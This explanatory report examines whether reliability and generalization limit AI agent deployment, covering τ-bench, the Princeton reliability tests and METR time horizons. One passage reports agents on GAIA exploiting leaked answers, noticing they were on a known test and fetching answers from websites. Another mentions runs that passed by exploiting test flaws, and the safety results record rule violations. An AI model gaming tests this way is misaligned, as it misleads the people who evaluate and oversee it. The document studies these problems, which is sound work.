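# Reliability and generalization as obstacles to deploying AI agents

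## What reliability and generalization mean for an AI agent, and who calls them the bottleneck

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but an agent can also search a company's records, change an entry, find that the change failed, and try another way.

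Many researchers and companies hold that poor reliability and poor generalization keep AI agents from doing more work. An unreliable agent may botch a request today that it handled yesterday, and an agent that generalizes poorly does worse in situations unlike those it was trained on. Proponents of this view often call the two problems a bottleneck, meaning that progress elsewhere won't help much until both improve. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what these terms mean, and people use them differently.

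### How an agent works

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call the scaffold. The scaffold first puts together a text for the model to read, containing the shop's rules (say, refunds within 30 days), a list of tools with instructions for using them, and the customer's message.

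The model responds with a request to look up the customer's orders using a tool. The scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text, finds a lamp that arrived twelve days ago, and requests a $60 refund. The payment system returns an error because the request did not name the original card. The model reads the error, looks up the card and tries again. After the refund is confirmed, the model writes to the customer, and the scaffold ends the run. The full record of actions and results is called the trajectory. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test agents, uses the common name ReAct for this alternation of reasoning and tool use.

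At each turn of the loop, the language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same request can lead to different trajectories. Each action also changes what the model reads next. If the agent picks the wrong order in the lookup, every later step starts from that order.

### What the terms mean

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, usually measure it as an average success rate. Reliability is how dependably the agent behaves, though some definitions include more than others. Mohammadi and colleagues include whether results stay stable over repeated runs and when inputs vary or tools fail.

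Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering. It has four parts:

- **Consistency:** the agent does the same thing when the same refund request comes in five times.
- **Robustness:** performance holds when the wording, the tools or the data formats change but the task does not. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same treatment as one who writes "cancel my subscription".
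- **Predictability:** the agent's stated confidence is a usable guide to whether it will succeed. This takes both calibration (agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate) and discrimination (higher confidence on the attempts that succeed). An agent that reports 80% confidence on every request and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration, but its confidence gives the shop no help in choosing which refunds to check.
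- **Safety:** the agent's failures are mild. A clumsy message to the customer is a smaller failure than a refund of $6,000.

Generalization is applying what the model learned in training to cases it did not see there. A case is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different range of situations than the training data. Suppose the customer paid for half of the lamp with a gift card from a shop that the company has since bought, and that shop's old refund rules still apply. Rewording the request would not make it an ordinary refund, so the agent has to work out something new.

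Robustness and generalization are easier to separate in theory than in practice. If an agent fails because an order system writes the day before the month, its designers could call that sensitivity to date formats or a gap in what it learned. Rabanser and colleagues themselves introduce robustness by noting that real use exposes agents to conditions that differ from their training. Outsiders also rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. They can build a new or odd task and infer that the model has seen little like it, but they can seldom prove it.

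### Two agents with the same average

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, but pass@k and pass^k together do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. τ-bench, a 2024 test that simulates customer service, introduced pass^k.

Suppose two agents both average 60% on a set of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the others, so its pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) and its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) are both 60%. Agent B has an independent 60% chance on every attempt at every task, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

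These two agents are the extreme cases. If p is an agent's success rate on a given task and attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all the tasks, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that averages 60% must then have a pass^5 between 7.8% and 60% and a pass@5 between 60% and 99%.

Which agent is more useful depends on the work. If a program can easily check each result, as tests can for some software, a company can run Agent B five times and will nearly always get a result that passes. Without such a check, or where an attempt cannot be undone, Agent B is hard to use at all, while Agent A is safe to use on the tasks it is known to handle. Variation can even be welcome. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper*, an essay that accompanied the reliability study, that a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible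 at its job.

### Where the two weaknesses meet

In daily use, an agent gets both familiar and unfamiliar requests. As an invented example, suppose 95% of the shop's requests are familiar and the agent succeeds on 99% of them, while 5% are unfamiliar and it succeeds on 60% of those. Overall success is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 97.05%. Out of 10,000 requests, 295 fail, of which 95 are familiar and 200 are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar 5% therefore account for about two thirds of the failures.

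About three requests in a hundred go wrong, for no reason that a manager can easily see. Most of these failures come from poor generalization, though to the shop they look like a reliability problem. If engineers made the agent perfect on familiar requests, overall success would rise only to 98%. If a new product line raised the share of unfamiliar requests to 20%, success would drop to 91.2% even though the agent hadn't changed. A company that had tested the agent only on familiar requests would have expected 99%.

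The shop could also reduce failures without changing the model, which matters for the dispute over what holds agents back. If it tidied its records and wrote down its old refund rules, so that only 1% of requests looked unfamiliar to the agent, failures would fall from 295 to 139 per 10,000.

### Who makes the claim

The fullest case that reliability is a bottleneck comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton University, who study the gap between how AI systems score on tests and how they perform in use. In an essay with Stephan Rabanser, they argue that reliability "will remain a barrier to deployment" unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. Their main evidence is a set of tests in which accuracy rose much faster than reliability over about two years of model releases. In response to a government request for information, the same Princeton group wrote that agents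 "behave inconsistently across runs, break under minor input variations" and cannot tell when they are likely to fail.

People who repeat the essay's claim tend to omit two of its limits. First, the claim concerns automation, where an agent acts without review. Rabanser and colleagues give a reliability "discount" to a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reads. Second, they say only that the gap *could* be one reason, and not the only one, why agents have not yet transformed the labor market.

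Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described reliability in terms of "nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. Next come 99%, 99.9% and so on, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. He thought the pattern holds where the consequences of failure are severe, which for him includes cars and serious commercial software but not casual programming or many other jobs.

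On generalization, Karpathy said that agents are not very good at "going off the data manifold of what exists on the internet", meaning that they struggle with situations unlike their training text. He guessed that models rely too heavily on remembered knowledge and might do better with less of it. He blamed other weaknesses too. When asked why companies did not yet use agents as employees, he began with their lack of ability, saying that they were not intelligent enough, used computers poorly, and could not learn on the job and remember. He was also holding agents to the high standard of an employee or intern one might hire. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted the next day that he preferred a different definition of an agent. Someone who asks only for a model that uses tools to finish a task could look at the same systems and find that they work.

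A month after Karpathy, Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called generalization the central problem. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He wanted to explain why models do so well on hard tests while their economic effect lags far behind. His example was a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

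Sutskever offered a possible explanation. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training adjusts it toward behavior that earns reward. Developers who want good scores at release take inspiration from the tests when they choose those tasks. If the models also generalize poorly, they will do better on the tests than on other useful work. Sutskever compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. A second student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever gave no measurements to support this explanation, and both interviews concern the models of late 2025.

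Among large companies, Amazon has repeatedly named reliability as an obstacle to deploying agents. In July 2025, its executive Rohit Prasad said an agent that is 90% accurate one day and 70% the next is "like a brilliant and inconsistent colleague" (BizTech, 2025). A year later Bryan Silverthorn, a director in Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), said the question was whether agents are "reliable enough to trust with real business processes", rather than whether they are capable (Ellison, 2026). In December 2026, executives of Amazon's cloud business similarly credited "provable trust", which includes automated reasoning and better visibility into what agents do, with moving agents into production (Faye, 2026).

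Amazon also sells remedies, so it has a commercial interest in its diagnosis. *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its cloud business as wanting to fix the problem of agents straying off task. Still, Amazon's research lab has put effort behind the idea. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes simulated "gyms" in which agents practice small, dull interactions with software until they get them right, much like Sutskever's first student. This practice should help with the interactions in the gyms, but how much it helps with others depends on how well the agents generalize.

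These statements make different claims. Karpathy's nines count successes, so by his measure an agent that succeeds 99.999% of the time is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that a higher success rate would not automatically raise them. They care about what the failures are like, and by their standard an agent with modest abilities can be very reliable within its limits. Agent A above would be a fair example if it also warned users about the 40% of tasks it cannot do. Sutskever is talking about how models learn. All three positions imply that agents will disappoint, but a developer would respond to each one differently.

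### The view that reliability follows from capability

If an agent fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, at most 0.5% of runs of five attempts can contain a failure, however the failures are distributed. Its pass^5, the share of runs in which all five attempts succeed, is therefore at least 99.5%, so its results can rarely differ between attempts. Developers might do best to keep raising capability, since reliability would improve as a result.

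In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still stood in the way of AI that could automate most intellectual work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists reliability and adaptability (learning on the job), along with trouble with long tasks, messy environments and work that is hard to check. The abstract of the full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, attributes much of the progress on such limitations to greater computing power for training and running models. That judgment is about the list as a whole, however, and AISI acknowledges that most of the people it interviewed already expected scaling to be enough.

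Rabanser and colleagues list this objection among the reasons they might be wrong. They reply that unsupervised work with high stakes needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. They concede that a straight line through their own data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, as in Karpathy's march of nines. Nobody in this exchange has measured how much work each cut takes for agents. Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, later ones could come faster, since the companies can put in more work each year. Stronger evidence against the objection comes from Princeton's summary of its tests, which reports that larger models tend to be better calibrated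 and more robust, but that smaller ones are often just as consistent or more so.

Patel raised a similar objection about generalization with Karpathy. He suggested that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense that would hold up in slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving cars down the road, and that language models now supply much of this without that extra work. Moving an agent into a new line of work might then resemble moving a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy agreed that models bring more general intelligence than a driving system does, but doubted that they deliver "magical generalization completely out of the box".

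### The view that the obstacle lies in organizations

Others place the main difficulty outside the model. When OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents, in February 2026, it told businesses that they were being slowed down by "how agents are built and run in their organizations", not by model intelligence. Like Amazon, OpenAI was selling a product that addresses the problem it described.

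The analyst Ben Lorica, who has less to sell, looked at deployments in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (2026), he concluded that getting agents into production often depends on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software. Much of what helped was investment made well before the current AI boom. He warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Cost and unclear goals can also be obstacles, separate from reliability. In a forecast that Ellison cites, the research firm Gartner named escalating costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls as reasons companies might cancel agent projects.

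Some of Lorica's cases do suggest that reliability is an obstacle. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, but engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica observes that companies limit agents in this way especially where mistakes have consequences. Companies might relax some of these limits if agents made fewer mistakes or gave better warning of them.

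Bad data and poor generalization are also hard to separate. An agent that issues a wrong refund because the policy document is out of date has a data problem, but a new employee might have noticed that the document looked old and asked. When a company cleans its records, it makes more of its requests familiar to the agent, as the shop did when it cut its failures from 295 to 139. Someone could accurately credit that gain to better integration, or say that the company spent money to work around an agent that generalizes poorly. It is more useful to ask whether fixing the data or improving the agent is cheaper, and the answer probably varies by company.

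### Three claims that evidence can test

The bottleneck claim runs together three statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Agents succeed inconsistently.** To test this, researchers run the same agent on the same task many times under the same conditions. The statement fails if pass^k stays close to the average success rate.
2. **Agents do worse when conditions change.** Here researchers compare an agent's results in familiar and altered settings. The comparison is only as good as the match in difficulty, because a new task may simply be harder, for people as well as for agents.
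3. **These two facts, more than others, limit deployment.** This is a statement about organizations, and laboratory tests of agents cannot establish it. It takes evidence about why companies hold back, and about what happens where they go ahead with agents that still make errors.

The deployment statement could be false even if the other two are true. A company may know that its agent is erratic and use it anyway because the output is easy to check. Another may have an agent that works well but no clear use for it. What companies permit is also weak evidence when their reasons are unknown. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveyed organizations that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year. Their share fell from 75% to 56% between July and August 2026. Unreliable agents could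 explain this drop, but so could a different mix of respondents or stricter legal departments.

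## Running the same task repeatedly: the Princeton reliability tests

The Princeton group ran 15 models repeatedly on two benchmarks and found evidence that agents succeed inconsistently. Other researchers had already had some trouble with one of the benchmarks, τ-bench.

### τ-bench and its errors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays each customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for a cheaper one. The agent sees the company's rules, the tools it can use and the customer's messages. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer any figures they needed. The agent can therefore pass with different wording each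 time, but it can also pass after breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

To estimate pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed), Yao and colleagues run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the benchmark's pass^k is the average over tasks. If an agent solves a task in 4 of 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and that shortcut comes out too high on average.

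The best agent in the 2024 tests, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks, but its pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25%. That pass^8 would have been about 2% if the agent had a 61.2% chance of solving every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. So GPT-4o could do some tasks reliably, but its results on many others changed from run to run.

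Some of that variation came from the simulated customers. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. They set the customers' temperature to 1, so the customers phrased the same request in different ways. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore measures some robustness to wording as well as consistency.

Faults in the tasks themselves were a larger problem. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs on the shop tasks and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they fixed. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found many more faults and concluded that inconsistencies in the airline tasks capped scores at about 70%, while errors in the shop tasks capped them at about 92%. Some customers, for example, had instructions to "pay with the credit card" when they had several on file.

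Citing that audit, Rabanser and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the other 26 lists the reasons for dropping the 24. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. Other tasks were vague or referred to dates already in the past. An agent that followed the policy would fail some of these tasks every time. On the vague ones, it could look inconsistent because the simulated customer answered its questions differently in each run.

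Later versions of the test still have some of these problems. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support tasks for a telecom company, in which the agent has to guide a customer who also has tools. Agents succeeded significantly less often than when they did everything themselves. According to Cuadron and colleagues, however, the benchmark kept the old airline and shop tasks without correcting their errors. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that strong models score substantially higher on the faulty tasks after repair, and that a separate scoring flaw had inflated some models' results. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, so the check cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. Current scores on these later versions are therefore too low for some agents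 and too high for others, and small differences between strong agents are weak evidence that one is better.

### How the Princeton tests work

Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 clean airline tasks. They added GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps before giving a short answer. People typically answer over 90% of these questions correctly. The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026).

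Each agent attempted the tasks under four conditions:

- **Plain repetition.** The design calls for five runs per task, at temperature zero where the model allows it. Some variation remains even then, for example because computers round numbers slightly differently when a server is busy.
- **Reworded instructions.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
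- **Tool faults.** Software made calls to tools fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and refused connections.
- **Changed formats.** Field names changed from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", for example, and times from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and checked whether the agent had broken any rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount.

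From these runs the group computes twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, with 1 the best score.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (mix) | Whether runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| | Trajectory (order) | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
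| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with tool faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
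| | Discrimination | How often a successful run gets higher confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are in the tasks that have one |

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task solved in all five of five runs scores 1, one solved in four scores 0.36, and one solved in three scores 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the agent never solves also scores 1, and one that it solves once in five runs scores 0.36.

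The three robustness metrics are ratios, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when the instructions change has a prompt robustness of 0.90, and so does an agent whose accuracy drops from 20% to 18%.

To measure calibration, the researchers group the runs by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that states 90% confidence every time and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.70. To measure discrimination, they pair every successful run with every failed one and calculate the share of pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

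The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. The overall score therefore doesn't include how much damage an agent's violations do.

### A wrong formula and leaked answers

The group has corrected its results since first releasing them. The original formula for outcome consistency used a variance estimate meant for inferring a large population's spread from a small sample. For pass-or-fail results, this overstated the spread by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, or 1.25 for five runs. So every task with mixed results scored below zero, and the software then set the score to zero. A task solved four times in five scored the same as one solved three times,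 and the metric only counted the tasks on which all runs agreed.

Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The group's first essay had reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The current scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87, although part of that increase comes from newer models.

The group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. Each task's correct answer was in the same folder as its input, and file paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a known test. In many cases agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The group removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common websites. It also added a missing software package, without which the agent had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A task that always fails for a technical reason like this gets a perfect score for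 outcome consistency.

The Princeton group had also had an earlier leak. It withdrew the results of a τ-bench scaffold whose worked examples included tasks from the test, according to its *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard*. The group says the general trend remained after the new corrections and also holds for the newest models it tested.

### What the tests found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages each agent's results over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest accuracy, but two less accurate agents are more reliable. The tracker does not cover Claude Opus 4.8, which the group had not yet had a chance to test, or any model released after May 2026, so it lacks the strongest agents of late 2026.

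**Consistency.** Agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it every time. They also tend to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Scores for the mix of actions range from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning, but matching another run's order is a stricter test than matching its mix of actions, so a lower score is unsurprising. Differences in order also may not matter much to a customer. Cuadron and colleagues compared runs on the airline tasks with successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing action cut the odds of success by 96% if it was one that changed the database, and by 19% if it was one that only looked something up. The Princeton trajectory scores treat both kinds of action alike, though a company that has to audit its agent's work may care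 about both.

Costs vary too. Resource scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 36% of the average, which makes budgeting harder.

Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Weak agents may also score as more consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, which uses the old formula, ranks three agents with accuracies of 34.7%, 20.0% and 28.1% as the most consistent. The second agent had the same result in every run on 72% of the tasks. Since only 20% of its runs succeeded, it must have failed at least 52% of the tasks every time. Both explanations could be true, but the metric cannot distinguish between them.

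**Robustness.** Agents handle tool faults better than reworded prompts. More than half of the 15 agents have a fault score of 1.00 on the tracker, while the median prompt score is 0.87. The group calls this counterintuitive because a server error is a real obstacle and a paraphrase should not be one.

However, the comparison overstates how well agents handle faults. In Rabanser and colleagues' code outline, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so a fault reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or 2.1%. An agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault, whereas rewording affects every run in its condition. The fault scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, but they don't show that agents would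 cope better with faults than with rewording if both were equally strong.

Some paraphrases also change the task. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which removes most of the reasoning the agent would have to do. Automatic paraphrasing can presumably also make a task harder by accident, and this may explain some of the lost accuracy.

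The effect of rewording also depends on the kind of task. Most of the strongest models lose little accuracy on τ-bench, where a reworded request still leads to the same few tool calls, but several lose much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading of an open question can start a different web search, and that later steps build on the misunderstanding.

**Predictability.** Newer models are better calibrated, but there has been less progress on discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence ratings separate its successful attempts from its failed ones. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but stalled on GAIA, and in some recent models it has worsened. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeds on 80.8% of τ-bench runs but scores 0.52 on discrimination, hardly better than chance. That score is imprecise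 because there are so few failures to compare, but a company could not use confidence ratings like these to decide which bookings to check.

Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings because commercial models generally don't expose the internal signals that other methods need. A separate model trained to spot failures might do better, so low discrimination in the self-ratings doesn't mean the failures are unpredictable.

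**Safety.** Recent models break far fewer rules, and most violations are of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common kind. The judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 model weaker than many of the agents it assesses, and the Princeton group lists its reliance on an AI judge as a limitation.

All these results come from using a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might handle errors or plan steps better. The agents also ran at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more reliable than they would be at the higher settings that sometimes give the best accuracy.

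### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The main result is that reliability lags behind accuracy. This is easy to see on a chart, but the two lines are on different scales, and one point of accuracy has no natural equivalent in points of reliability.

The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and still has a reliability of 0.69. Its robustness is 0.92, because a weak agent can keep nearly all of its small success rate when conditions change. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, because it fails many tasks on every run. From this agent's scores, reliability could rise by at most 0.31, while accuracy could rise by 0.83.

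A fairer comparison is the percentage by which each shortfall shrinks. From the least to the most reliable agent on the tracker, the failure rate falls from 83.3% to 25.4%, or by about 70%, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by about 58%. Reliability still trails on this measure, but not by much.

More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable. The six agents with accuracy above 65% are also the six most reliable, and the correlation between the two scores across all 15 agents is about 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from how predictability is scored. An agent that reports full confidence after every run gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, and the group found severe overconfidence on τ-bench. When such an agent solves more tasks, its predictability score rises even if it is no better at recognizing its failures. Predictability accounts for about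 three quarters of the reliability gap between the top and bottom agents.

This arithmetic helps the Princeton argument in one way, because the overall score would have risen even less without it. But it also makes the metrics less independent of accuracy than the group intended. The remaining parts of the score, consistency and robustness, also have problems. Robustness was already near its ceiling, and an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency.

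Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829 for the model OpenAI released four months later. Accuracy rose by 19 points, but consistency rose by only 0.034, as the headline finding would suggest.

These published figures appear to come from three runs per task, not five. An accuracy of 60.3% matches 47 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) gives that percentage. The consistency scores also fit three runs. If there were three runs, we can estimate how many tasks each agent solved every time, sometimes or never.

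| Result over three runs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 12 or 13 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |
| Solved sometimes | 6 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Never solved | 7 or 8 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

Consistency barely changed because the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five. But the number of tasks the agent solved every time rose by about six. Pass^3 rose from at most 50% to at least 69%, a gain at least as large as the gain in accuracy. An airline deciding how many kinds of request to hand over would see rapid progress in pass^3 but not in outcome consistency. These results cover only one pair of models on 26 tasks, so they can't settle the general question, but they show that an agent can become much more useful in practice while its consistency score stays flat.

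The results on GAIA support the headline better. The group reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable there than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, against 0.84 on τ-bench. Gemini Flash did improve on GAIA, however. Between versions 2.5 and 3.5, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and its reliability from 0.74 to 0.84. Reliability does seem to have improved least on open-ended work, where a company would also find it hardest to list in advance the requests that an agent can handle.

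The definition of reliability is also disputed. Engineers traditionally define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. By that definition, success under realistic conditions, which has improved a great deal, is a large part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this definition but argue that it does not yet suit agents, because nobody can list all the conditions an agent will meet and people disagree about what counts as a failure (for example, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route). They present their metrics as a working substitute while the field develops something more formal. They also say they chose the metrics before running the experiments, and so did not pick them to show slow improvement.

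### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address critics' argument that reliability follows from capability. They agree that a perfect agent is automatically consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence, but call the argument "practically vacuous" for real agents. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and researchers keep building harder ones as agents improve, so the group expects imperfect accuracy to remain normal for the foreseeable future.

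That reply works better for research than for deployment. Benchmark designers can always find harder tasks, but an airline's refund requests don't get harder because a new model comes out. An agent can be mediocre on the newest benchmark and almost perfect at the job a particular company gives it.

The critics are right about consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², whichever tasks it fails. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, which still allows very erratic behavior, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Somewhere in that range, working separately on consistency stops being worth much. The most accurate agents on the tracker are at about 80%, so the metric is still informative for them.

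The group's second reply contrasts Agents A and B, which are equally accurate. Only Agent A's failures are confined to particular tasks, so engineers can debug them or send those tasks to a person. The group adds that benchmark accuracy conceals fragility, since an agent may do well on a task's original wording and badly on a slight variation. A defender of the capability view could answer that a test that included the variations would count these failures as ordinary errors, which developers would then have the usual reasons to fix. That seems right, but few benchmarks include such variations, and the Princeton tests are useful partly because they do.

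Consistency is also unwelcome in some creative work, and Rabanser and colleagues add that training an agent to behave uniformly might stop it from exploring new strategies. They say users can reweight or drop metrics that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable advice for a company choosing an agent, but it weakens any general claim that agents have or have not become more reliable, because the result depends on the weights.

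High accuracy is a poorer substitute for discrimination than for any other metric. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds and gets 99% of them right. If it assigns its lowest confidence to the 100 it got wrong, a clerk can find them all by checking only those 100 cases. If its confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, the clerk would have to check about 5,000 cases to find half of them, and most companies would either accept the losses or have a person review every refund.

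## Success rates on longer tasks: METR's time horizons

The Princeton tests used fairly short tasks, such as changing a flight or looking up an answer. Many jobs that companies want to give agents are longer, and agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

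METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, partly because agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one. The best agents' horizons have since grown from about an hour to about a working week. But agents still fail half the time on tasks this long, and nobody knows how long a task the same agents could finish 99 times in 100.

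### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

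METR then connects a model to a scaffold and has the agent attempt each task six times, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, and METR normally counts those runs as failures.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. In a March 2026 analysis of its own statistics, METR gives a formula that can be rewritten as

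p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the chance is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the agent's actual record of successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon for any success rate p is then h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 50% this is simply h, and at 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

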